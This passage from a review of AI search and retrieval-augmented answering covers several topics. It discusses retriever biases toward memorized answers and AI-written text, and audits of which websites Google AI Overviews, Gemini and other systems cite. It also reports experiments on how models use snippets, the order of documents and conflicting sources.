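These biases make answers false only if wrong pages tend to be shorter, more direct or closer in wording to the question than right ones. Nobody seems to have measured this for the web as a whole, but writing such pages can be profitable. Kim recalled "content farms" that paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic, and Google set up its page quality team around that time.

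### Retrievers that look for the answer they remember

A retriever usually starts out as a language model, so it already contains many facts. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested whether these facts affect the ranking.

Take the question of where Marie Curie was born. The researchers would first measure how strongly the retriever's underlying model favors the known answer, Warsaw, over an alternative such as Vienna:

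x = log p(Warsaw) − log p(Vienna)

If the model gives Warsaw a probability of 0.40 and Vienna 0.05, x is the log of their ratio, log 8, or about 2.1. The next step would be to compare the retrieval scores of "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie was born in Vienna". If the retriever matched only the person and the type of fact, x would not predict the difference between those scores.

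It predicted the difference for all eight retrievers. The correlations ranged from 0.21 for DPR, an early retriever, to 0.52 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Squared, these correlations mean that x accounts for between 4% and 27% of the variation in score differences.

A harder test compared a sentence that contained the remembered answer with one that stated the right type of fact but gave a wrong answer. In the Curie example, the choice would be between "Marie Curie worked in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie was born in Vienna". The correlations were weaker, at 0.13 to 0.30, but still positive for every retriever. The more strongly the model favored the remembered answer, the more its score shifted toward the sentence that contained it, even though that sentence did not answer the question.

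This bias can make search results more truthful. The known answers came from a database of facts, so a retriever that favored them in the first test usually favored the true sentence. In the second test, the sentence the researchers counted as the better match was usually false. Some information about truth therefore enters the score through the retriever's memory.

A retriever can favor wrong pages when the facts it learned in training are out of date. One trained before Spain won its fourth men's European Championship in July 2024 might favor pages that credit Spain with three titles. Search is most useful for questions like this, whose answers have changed since training. If the model that writes the answer has the same outdated memory, the retrieved pages will seem to confirm it.

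Questions with several right answers are another problem. On a set of them, every retriever the team evaluated tended to rank the answer it had memorized above equally valid ones. Someone who asks about treatments for a disease might therefore get pages about the best-known treatment and miss the others. Abdallah and colleagues found a similar preference for famous answers in models that answered without search, so the two effects could add up.

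Avigad and colleagues expect the bias to grow as retrievers are built on more knowledgeable models, but their evidence is thin. The larger of the two Qwen3 retrievers had a lower correlation than the smaller one in the first test (0.47 against 0.52) and almost the same correlation in the second. The experiments also used single-sentence passages and one-word answers, and included only cases where the model already favored the known answer. The effect could be weaker on longer, messier web pages.

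### Whether retrievers prefer AI-written text

In 2023 and 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that retrievers rank text written by language models above human text with the same meaning, which they called "source bias". If retrievers do this, AI-written pages could crowd out human ones in search results, and then in the answers of search-augmented models.

Xion and Nejdl (2026) repeated the experiment in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* and found the same result. They mixed human-written passages with rewrites by Llama 2, a 2023 model, and searched the combined collection. On a set of scientific claims, the retriever ANCE ranked a relevant human passage first for 15.3% of queries and a relevant AI rewrite first for 24.7%.

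But all the retrievers in this first comparison had been trained on MS MARCO, so Xion and Nejdl also tested versions without that training. Those versions did not consistently prefer AI text. Without the training, Contriever put human passages first more often than AI ones, by 27.7% to 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, it favored AI text by 31.0% to 24.0%.

Huang and colleagues confirmed this pattern on a larger scale, with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. They subtracted the AI share of the top five results from the human share, giving more weight to higher places, so a negative score means a preference for AI text. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels scored negative on all 14 datasets, and 61 of those 70 results were statistically significant. General-purpose embedding models, which learn from a wider mix of data, varied much more. BCE favored human text on 12 datasets,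 while GTE favored AI text on 13.

The team also trained three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO, and 38 of the 42 results afterwards were negative, meaning the retriever preferred AI text. On one dataset, though, training weakened Contriever's preference for AI text, from −0.273 to −0.004. Training on MS MARCO's labels seems to pull retrievers toward a mild preference for AI text, including some that started with a strong one.

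The reason the labels have this effect is less certain, but the predictability of the text is probably at most a small part of it. AI text and the MS MARCO passages that people labeled as relevant both have low perplexity, meaning they are easy for a language model to predict, so a retriever could learn to reward predictable text. But across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and score. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retrievers' own networks and found that it agreed with relevance at close to chance level.

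Huang and colleagues reduced the bias in two ways. They chose negatives that resembled the positives in style, so that style no longer helped to tell them apart, and they removed the part of the embedding that reflected the difference in style. Both methods are based on the view that the bias comes from the training data.

The rewrites in these experiments were meant to keep the meaning of the originals, so ranking them first would not by itself make an answer false. The preference would reduce truthfulness if the AI-written pages it favors were wrong more often than the human-written pages they displace. Neither experiment tested that, and how many real citations are AI-written pages is a separate question.

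## Which websites AI search engines cite

Researchers study which sites commercial AI search systems cite by running source audits, in which they send a system many questions and record its citations. Experiments on open retrievers can't provide this information. Several audits have found that AI search often cites less popular websites than ordinary search returns.

### How an audit works and what it misses

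An auditor starts with questions, such as real queries from a search log. A program submits each one and saves the links in the AI answer and on the ordinary results page. The auditor then looks up each site in outside lists. Most audits measure popularity with Tranco, a list that researchers built for this kind of work and that ranks the million most popular sites. Many measure credibility with Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets on accuracy and political lean.

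For the question about Spain's titles, an audit might record that an answer cited uefa.com and a fan site but miss a third page that the model read and did not cite. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) estimates that Gemini and Sonar, a model from the AI search company Perplexity, leave about three relevant websites uncited per query on average. GPT-4o seemed to leave almost none uncited, but the paper attributes this mostly to OpenAI's logs, which include only some of the pages. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating the displayed citations as a complete record of what a system retrieved.

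Outsiders can't check whether the pages an AI search engine uses but doesn't cite resemble the ones it cites. The engine could take a claim from a forum and cite a newspaper for it.

A cited page may also contribute very little. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI summaries with the pages they cited. The summaries drew disproportionately on Wikipedia and underused social media and forums by up to 22 percentage points.

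Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put 55,936 queries to six AI systems and found that 82% of the responses from xAI's Grok and 38% of Gemini's contained no links. Percentages in a citation audit therefore describe only the answers that contain links.

Audit results also go out of date quickly. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) repeated their queries after about two months. The pages from the two rounds overlapped by 45% for ordinary Google results but only 18% for AI Overviews. Most of the audits described here tested models from 2024 or 2025.

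### Three Google systems compared

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of Google's own systems. On December 7 and 8, 2025, the researchers sent 11,500 queries to Google Search and to Gemini 2.5 Flash with search switched on, and saved any AI Overview that Google showed. Real users had typed 5,000 of the queries, and the rest included shopping searches, debate questions and requests for local services. The comparisons use the 7,439 queries for which all three systems returned sources.

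The team measured overlap by dividing the number of pages two lists share by the number of distinct pages across both. For example, two lists of nine pages each that share three pages contain 15 distinct pages, so their overlap is 3/15, or 0.2. The average overlap was 0.18 between Search and AI Overviews, 0.16 between Search and Gemini, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Overlap was lowest between the two AI systems, although Google builds AI Overviews on a version of Gemini.

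Random variation does not explain these low figures. Two runs of the same query had an overlap of 0.78 for Search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Disagreement this large also occurs between ordinary search engines. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of each list, Google's ordinary results scored 0.23 against AI Overviews, 0.21 against Gemini and 0.14 against Bing's ordinary results, though the Bing figure comes from only 100 queries.

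*Answer Bubbles* reports that AI Overviews and ordinary Google results share 68% of their 100 most-cited domains. This is compatible with the low overlap, because two systems can draw on the same sites overall and still return different pages for any given question.

The next table gives Grossman and colleagues' results on popularity and credibility. The last row comes from a separate set of queries about what each member of the U.S. Congress and each runner-up in the last election was known for.

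| | Google Search | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries whose first source was one of the 1,000 most popular sites | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Share of all sources that came from those 1,000 sites | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| Rated sources on politicians with questionable credibility | 10.6% | 11.4% | 15.0% |

Over the whole list of sources, AI Overviews cite very popular sites about as much as Search does, but they put them first much less often. First place may not mean the same thing in both systems. In Search it goes to the page that the ranker scored highest, while in an AI Overview it goes to the first link shown, which need not be the first page the model read. The gap between Gemini and Search persists over the whole list, so it is harder to attribute to the order of the links.

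Grossman and colleagues also compared the systems query by query, accounting for each site's type and popularity. Both AI systems were less likely than Search to cite popular sites, especially those ranked between 1,000 and 10,000. They also cited government and educational institutions less often and YouTube more often.

### Publishers that block Google's AI crawler

Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers, including the *New York Times*, the BBC, CNN, Reuters and *Nature*, although each appeared for at least 20 queries in both Search and AI Overviews. It never cited Facebook, TikTok, Yelp or IMDb either. Grossman and colleagues found that all these sites block Google-Extended in their robots.txt files, which list what automated visitors may use. Sites use this block to tell Google not to train Gemini on their pages or use them to ground Gemini's answers, and Google evidently complies.

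Some of Gemini's shift away from popular sites is therefore due to publishers choosing to block it. Changing the ranking formula could not bring Reuters back into its answers. Blocking doesn't explain the whole shift, though, because Gemini still cited popular sites less in the query-by-query comparison, which took blocking into account.

Blocking could also lower the quality of the pages that remain. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, cite earlier research that found reputable news sites blocked AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites did. But the sites that Gemini lost include Facebook and TikTok, where nobody checks most posts before they appear.

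AI Overviews cited sites that block Google-Extended less often than Search did, even though Google says that blocking it has no effect on AI Overviews. The audit doesn't establish why. Sites that block AI crawlers may differ from other sites in ways the comparison did not capture.

### Popularity in other audits

Kirsten and colleagues sent 4,706 queries to Google and five AI systems in September 2025. They collected Google's top 100 results, rather than the usual ten, to see how far down the AI systems' sources ranked. On average, 53% of the domains in an AI Overview were missing from the top 10 ordinary results, and 27% from the top 100. Tranco's list of a million popular sites included 89% of the sites in ordinary results and 81% to 86% of those cited by the AI systems.

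The exception was a version of GPT-4o that can answer with or without searching. It cited less than one page per query on average, but the sites it cited were often very popular. Their median Tranco rank, where a lower number means a more popular site, was 1,124, compared with 2,352 for Google's ordinary results and 5,647 for Sonar.

Zhang and colleagues also found that ChatGPT stood apart. Their median ranks were:

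| System | Median Tranco rank of cited sites |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 |
| Google (ordinary results) | 746 |
| Perplexity | 1,362 |
| Google AI Mode | 1,809 |
| Bing (ordinary results) | 2,412 |
| Grok | 2,507 |
| Gemini | 3,805 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 3,912 |

Five of the six AI systems cited less popular sites than Google did, but only three cited less popular sites than Bing did, so whether AI search seems to cite unusually obscure sites depends partly on the search engine used for comparison.

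Aral and colleagues found the opposite, that AI search favors the 1,000 most visited sites. They measured popularity with a list from the network company Cisco, which reflects how often devices look up a site's address, whether or not anyone is reading a page there. They also simulated users in 243 countries, while Grossman and colleagues simulated a phone in Newark, New Jersey.

The paper shows the size of the difference only in a plot, and another of its results suggests the opposite. Of the domains in AI Overviews, 23.3% were missing from Cisco's list of the million most popular domains, compared with 21.2% of those in ordinary results. These percentages may pool results across queries, while the main comparison averages them query by query. Still, the evidence that AI Overviews favor popular sites looks weaker than the evidence against it.

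AI search may cite less popular sites partly because it uses less social media, and social media sites are among the most visited on the web. In *Answer Bubbles*, social media and forums supplied 13.4% of the links in ordinary Google results, 8.5% of those in AI Overviews and 0.1% of those from GPT-4o mini with search. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for 300 queries about consumer electronics, with social sites making up 34% of Google's sources, 8% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The less popular source may well be better, for example when a system cites a specialist review site instead of a Reddit thread.

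Query fan-out, which uses narrower queries, is another likely cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest it explains why 37% of the domains in their data appeared only in AI answers.

AI systems may also prefer newer pages, which have had less time to collect links. Chen and colleagues found that the median electronics page was 62 to 90 days old in the AI systems' citations and 130 days old in Google's results. For cars, the median was 148 to 217 days for the AI systems and 493 days for Google. These medians are rough because they could date only 43% to 93% of the pages, depending on the system and the topic.

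These findings count somewhat against the argument that popularity makes AI answers false. If AI search made more errors than ordinary search because it gave popularity more weight, its sources should be more popular, but in most of these comparisons they are less popular. Popularity could still contribute to false answers in both kinds of search. Just 1,000 sites supplied more than a quarter of Gemini's sources and more than a third of those in AI Overviews. Ordinary rankings also seem to carry over to AI search to some extent. When an AI system in Zhang and colleagues' data cited a domain that also appeared in the ordinary results, the domain's most common position there was first. Tranco ranks whole sites, so none of these audits measured how many links or clicks the cited page had.

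### Are the less popular sites less credible?

Four audits compared the credibility of AI search's sources with that of ordinary search's, and they disagree.

| Audit | Which sources had ratings | Result for AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | About half, on questions about politicians | Slightly worse for AI Overviews, worse for Gemini |
| Aral and colleagues | About 20% | Worse |
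| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | 60% for AI Overviews, 49% for the first page | Better |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mainly news and media sites | Better than Google for four of six systems, worse than Bing for all six |

The missing ratings are a serious problem because raters mostly cover well-known news outlets, so audits have the least information about the obscure sites that the question concerns. For politicians, questionable sites made up 15.0% of Gemini's rated sources. If half of its sources had ratings, questionable sites made up between 7.5% and 57.5% of all its sources, depending on how many of the unrated ones were questionable. The same calculation for Search gives 5.3% to 55.3%. The extremes are implausible, but the unrated sites could easily widen or reverse a difference of 4.4 percentage points.

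"Questionable" is also a broad label, because Grossman and colleagues applied it to both medium and low ratings. Low-rated sites made up only 0.2% of the rated sources in Search, 0.5% in AI Overviews and 0.6% in Gemini. Aral and colleagues merged the two groups too, so their "low credibility" sources include medium-rated outlets.

The favorable result comes from 7,583 AI Overviews collected in March and April 2026. On a scale where Reuters scores 1 and Facebook 0.407, the rated sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.732 and those on the first page of results averaged 0.611. AI Overviews scored higher in all 19 topic categories, although the difference was not statistically significant in three small ones. But the researchers saved about 32 first-page links per query instead of the usual ten, so the links probably included video panels and social posts, which would lower the first-page average.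 Also, half of the queries were about sports.

Zhang and colleagues rated sites' credibility from −10 to 10, and a few sites dominated the systems' average scores. Gemini had the lowest average, 2.16, and 41% of its rated citations were to Wikipedia, which scores −0.9. Bing had the highest, 4.38, largely because 28% of its rated sources were pages on bing.com, which scores 6.3. These averages are poor evidence about truthfulness, because a system can score higher by linking to bing.com than by citing Wikipedia.

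These comparisons don't show that AI search generally cites less credible sites. The clearest case of an engine that does is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came last in both audits that included it. A plausible reason is that the publishers' blocking removed Reuters and the BBC but not Fandom, a network of fan sites, or Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. On questions about politicians, Gemini cited both Fandom and Grokipedia more often than Search did.

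When AI systems cite news, they mostly cite reputable outlets. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) draws on 366,087 citations from real conversations with models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. About 9% of the citations led to news sites. Between 90% and 96% of the rated news citations went to high-quality outlets, depending on the company. The paper does not compare this with ordinary search, and it does not analyze the other 91% of citations, which led to sites ranging from government pages to social media.

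AI search engines can cite a credible source for a claim that the source doesn't support. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* split the overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each against the cited pages. The pages did not support 11% of the claims, and this share had little to do with how credible the sources were.

### AI-written pages among the sources

Obscure sites also account for most of the AI-written pages that AI search cites. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They were able to extract the text of 19,154 cited pages, and Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

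The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. Most sites appeared only once, which makes them hard to vet in advance. One of the largest sources of AI-generated pages was factually.co, a self-described AI-powered research tool with a homepage disclaimer that it isn't perfect.

The true share is probably higher than 16%. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material.

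Allaham and Diakopoulos did not run the same questions through an ordinary search engine, so their study can't establish that AI search favors AI-written pages. The figures fit the laboratory finding that some retrievers rank such text higher, but they could also arise because the web contains so much of it. The researchers also did not check whether the AI-written pages were accurate, and some of those pages were on government sites.

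### Concentration and political lean

The audits also differ on how concentrated citations are, but their results are compatible because a system can cite a wide range of sites overall and still use only a few news agencies for news. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the five most-cited sites received 20.0% of the citations in AI Overviews, while the top five sites on the first page of results received 47.0% of the links. Yang found that 20 outlets received 67.3% of OpenAI's news citations, with Reuters alone receiving 22.8%. The comparable share for 20 outlets was 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's.

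The Gini index, the usual measure of concentration, also causes confusion because it can rise when a system's citations become more diverse. It is 0 when every cited site gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a few sites get nearly all of them. For example, a system that cites two sites ten times each has a Gini index of 0. If it then cites eight more sites once each, the index rises to 0.51, even though the top two sites' share of citations falls from 100% to 71%.

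Similarly, in Yang's data, Perplexity's models had a higher Gini index than Google's (0.77 against 0.69), although their top 20 outlets had a smaller share of the citations. Perplexity's models cited 1,430 news outlets, many only once or twice, while Google's cited 881. Zhang and colleagues found slightly lower Gini indexes for AI systems (0.76 to 0.86) than for Google and Bing (0.87 and 0.89). That small difference is hard to interpret because AI systems also cite fewer pages per answer.

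Yang classified the political lean of outlets by whether Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. Most news citations went to centrist outlets. Left-leaning outlets received 14.5% of OpenAI's news citations and roughly a quarter of Google's and Perplexity's, while right-leaning outlets received about 1% or less of each company's. Zhang and colleagues used ratings of the outlets themselves and also found that citations leaned left on average in every system, including ordinary Google and Bing. All six AI systems leaned further left than Google on average, but only Grok and Perplexity leaned further left than Bing.

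Aral and colleagues found the reverse for AI Overviews, which cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones than ordinary search results did. The other two audits did not report on AI Overviews separately, so differences between the products may explain the conflicting findings. None of this is direct evidence about truthfulness, because an outlet can lean either way and still report accurately.

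Users' ratings are unlikely to push companies toward better sources. Yang examined 1,534 cases in which someone compared two answers that both cited news and picked the one they preferred. Neither the quality nor the political lean of the cited outlets was significantly related to the choice, but people tended to prefer the longer answer.

### When different sources lead to different answers

Different sources affect an answer's truthfulness only if they change what it says. Grossman and colleagues tested this by making trivial edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark. They compared the sources and wording of each system's answers before and after the edit. The more the sources changed, the more the wording changed, with a correlation of 0.62 for AI Overviews and 0.55 for Gemini.

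This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the sources caused the change. A question with one obvious answer might produce both stable sources and stable wording. Because the measure counted shared words, two answers that both gave Spain four titles could score as very different, while otherwise identical sentences saying "three titles" and "four titles" would score as nearly the same.

Kirsten and colleagues found more stability when they looked at topics instead of words. Most of the pages behind AI Overviews had changed after two months, but the overviews covered about as many of the relevant topics as before. Direct answers to yes-or-no questions were less stable. When the team repeated these questions five minutes later, 9% to 27% of the answers changed, depending on the system and its settings. For example, an AI Overview first denied that the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre,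 then said it does. Some of these changes could come from randomness in how the model generates text, even when the sources stay the same.

Sometimes an error can be traced to a single page. Hours before a boxing match in December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua". The AI Overview named Jake Paul as the winner. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained this claim.

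Facebook is one of the most popular sites on the web, so a ranker that ranked popular sites higher would not have excluded the post. If the system had counted the sources that agreed, the count would not have supported the answer. A different ranking might have excluded the post, but a model that checked the date of the fight could have avoided the mistake using the same pages.

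## How models use the pages they are given

The false boxing result required both a satirical post among the sources and a model that repeated it. Premise 3 of the argument, that models repeat what they are given without discounting it enough, concerns the model's role. Whether the premise is true depends heavily on the question. If a model learned the answer in training, it can weigh a bad page against that answer, but its training gives it very little to weigh against a page about this morning's news.

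### How much answers depend on search

Models should need search most for same-day news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on such news for 14 days in February 2026. Each day they turned new articles from six regional BBC services into multiple-choice questions about details such as dates, places and figures, for a total of 2,100 questions. With search switched on, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

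On one day in April, the chatbots scored 87% with the five answer options and about 71% without them. Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers slipped a false premise into the question.

Turning search off lowered the models' accuracy on the U.S. and Canadian questions by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing would score 20%, so the models could still work out many answers from what they knew about the people and events.

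The researchers then had three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. All three agreed on only 54.5% of them, so the share attributed to each cause is approximate.

| Cause of the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Search found nothing sufficiently relevant | 38.8% |
| Search found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| The answer was malformed | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the evidence it had found | 8.2% |
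| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organization | 4.5% |
| The model misread the right source | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates or dropped a qualifier | 3.3% |

The top two rows make up 71.5% of the errors, or about 8.5% of all answers. Better ranking would not have prevented all of these. Some of the pages may have been missing from the index or closed to AI crawlers, and in other cases the model may have worded its search badly.

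Some of the answers in the second row may be true. A BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant mariners. One model found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and its answer of 10% was faithful to that page. Suzgun and colleagues counted the answer as wrong because the question came from the BBC article, but the two figures differ in scope and date, so both could be correct.

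Suzgun and colleagues conclude that models almost always extract the correct answer once they have the correct source. This supports the first half of premise 3, that models repeat what they are given, and explains why a page that is slightly off target is so harmful.

Models could often answer correctly without the original article because other outlets had reported the same facts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, which restricts AI crawlers, but still answered nine in ten questions correctly.

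Accuracy was 79.3% for the Hindi service and 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five, and every chatbot did worst on Hindi. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, gives the error rate of the five stronger chatbots as about 16% for Hindi and 5–8% for the other services.

English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet, but it received only 3.1% of the citations, so it can't explain the gap alone. It is better seen as one sign of a wider pattern in which Hindi questions lead to English pages with different details. The researchers sent all queries from servers in the United States, which may have exaggerated the pattern. BBC Hindi also carries more local stories, which chatbots handled badly in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not close it.

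Answers to health questions seem to depend less on the pages. Agnoli and colleagues compared AI Overviews that cited sources with the few hundred that cited none. Overviews with citations earned 39.2% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those without earned 40.4%. One explanation is that Gemini answers many medical questions from memory and adds citations afterwards. We can't tell from this comparison whether that is true, because an overview without citations may still have drawn on pages it did not display.

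### Errors made with the right page in hand

A model can also go wrong after retrieval has succeeded. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that about one in nine of the claims checked lacked support in the cited pages. None of the cited pages mentioned 7.0% of all the claims checked, a cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

One overview stated that Artemis II, a crewed space mission, orbits the Moon, but a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Better ranking could not have prevented this error, because the system had already selected a page with the correct information.

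One in nine is probably too high an estimate of Google's mistakes. The researchers did not collect the text of social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closings also changed between when Google wrote an overview and when the researchers saved its sources.

Agnoli and colleagues found much weaker support in AI Overviews on health. Their questions were longer and harder, with a median of 31 words, whereas *Measuring Google AI Overviews* used trending searches. They also used a different checking program, which was stricter than human readers, though they corrected for this. Because of these differences, comparing the two studies reveals little about whether Google does worse on health. Within the data for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, health claims were the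 best supported of any topic, at 94.8%.

### Answering from the search results alone

A model that searches usually receives a list of titles and short extracts, called snippets, and then selects which pages, if any, to open. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied this step with 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. They found that GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, opened no page in 53.6% of the cases where it used its own web search.

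In one of these cases, the researchers asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had replaced him on March 1. Such errors were uncommon, and Luna answered 93.5% of the plain questions correctly.

The team then gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same search results, which always included a page with the current answer. The models' answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when they relied on snippets alone and 1.3% of the time when they cited a page they had opened.

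Part of this gap may arise because Qwen3-8B, the least accurate model in the group, supplied many of the snippet-only answers. It opened no page in 76.0% of its searches. A second test avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the right page in the results, it accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sports. When the researchers put the same page directly into its input, it accepted none. gpt-oss-20b accepted 11 of 47 claims when it had to find the page and 1 of 50 when it was given the page.

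A correct page among the results was often not enough for these models to answer correctly. Even when the ranker puts the right page first, the model may give an outdated answer if the snippet doesn't show what has changed.

Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 errors in 49 to 8. To find out why models fail even when the prompt includes the right page, Walters and colleagues gave three open models a prompt that stated a player's old club as fact and included his current Wikipedia page. They then estimated how strongly each layer of the network favored the old and new clubs. When Qwen3-8B failed, the first of the upper layers favored the new club, but the final layers favored the old one.

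In these cases the model gave the retrieved page too little weight, which is the opposite of what premise 3 describes. A model trained to discount its sources more could make this error more often.

### Whether the order of the pages matters

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024) reported the best-known finding on order, which is that models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long input and make better use of information near the beginning or end.

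Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, reproduced this on a small scale. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B five passages, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was 80.8% with that passage first, 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last, next to the question.

The effect of position nearly disappeared when the five passages came from a real retriever and reranker. The team tried five orderings, including a random one and two designed to exploit the model's position bias. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 74.3% and 75.5% on all of them. None of the other orderings did significantly better than the random one for any of the four models.

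Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to distracting passages that also rank highly. They call a passage highly distracting if it lacks the answer but is very likely to make the model give one anyway. More than 60% of the questions had at least one such passage among the top ten, usually near the top. Moving the top-ranked passages to the best positions therefore promotes distracting passages along with useful ones. Better retrievers found more distracting passages as well as more relevant ones.

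These were trivia questions, and a distracting passage seldom directly contradicts the right answer. Order matters more when one page contradicts another, as in Han and colleagues' health experiment. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, the reasoning model o3-mini was least affected by order, while Qwen3-8B did notably better when the correct evidence came first.

The most recent experiment suggests that order has a larger effect when the model does its own searching. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) invented small worlds, each described in 19 to 29 short documents, and asked questions such as who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results always had one document naming the right person, one naming the wrong person and one that was irrelevant. The researchers changed only whether the right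 or the wrong document came first. The model could make three calls, each to search or to open a document.

For seven of the ten models, the table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model gave the wrong name when the wrong document came first. In the comparison condition, the model received all the relevant documents in full and did not search.

| Model | Increase when searching | Increase with all documents supplied | Searches with no choice of answer |
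|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

The two conditions also differ in how much evidence the model has, which complicates the comparison. In the paper's worked example, three of the five relevant documents supported the right answer, so a model that received all five could follow the majority. A model that searched once and opened two documents would typically see one on each side, with no way to tell which was correct. In that case, it is sensible to report the disagreement. GLM-5 did so in 89% of its searches, which helps explain its small order effect, while Opus 5 did so in only 3%. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that many models favor whichever document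 ranks first when the evidence is tied.

The order of the documents affected which ones Opus 5 read, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it affected how the model weighed two documents it had usually opened. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 of 200 trials and never gave the wrong name in those. It gave the wrong name in 43% of the other 142. Sol opened the right document in 193 trials and still gave the wrong name in 69% of them.

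In Shah and Ozgur's *Synthetic Web*, accuracy collapsed in six leading models when a single false article competed with all the true ones, so a tie between true and false articles can't explain the drop. Accuracy fell because the models stopped searching early, which gave the first result more influence than it would have had if they had kept looking.

A wrong guess in the user's question can have a similar effect. Xiao and Yu added one to some questions, in the form "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane", and asked the model to check it. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points and Luna's by 43.5, while Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no measurable loss. The two OpenAI models were much less likely even to find a document supporting the right answer. The search tool matched keywords, so a query containing the wrong name returned documents that mentioned that name. Every model used the same index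 and ranking formula, so the difference came from the queries they chose.

### Whose version wins when pages disagree

Earlier studies of conflicting pages looked mostly at the pages' content. Wan and colleagues (2024) built ConflictingQA, a collection of disputed questions with documents on each side. They gave models one document from each side and examined how relevance and style affected which document the answer agreed with. They also found that models' estimates of how much a document influenced their answers were poor.

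Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, asked whether models' answers depend on who makes a claim. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They invented people, places and products to keep the models from relying on memory, and created 7,440 pairs of tables, with each pair disagreeing about one fact, such as a person's nationality. They also invented the sources, which were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users.

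The model had to choose between answer A, from one table, and answer B, from the other. The researchers measured the probability it gave to A without any sources (context C) and again after they had attributed each table to a source (context C′). The source preference for that pair is the difference:

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source. The researchers then attribute A to a social media user and B to a government agency, and the probability of A falls to 0.35. SP is the difference, −0.20, a shift of 20 percentage points toward the government's version. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference for one answer that doesn't depend on its source. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders so that a preference for the first table would cancel out.

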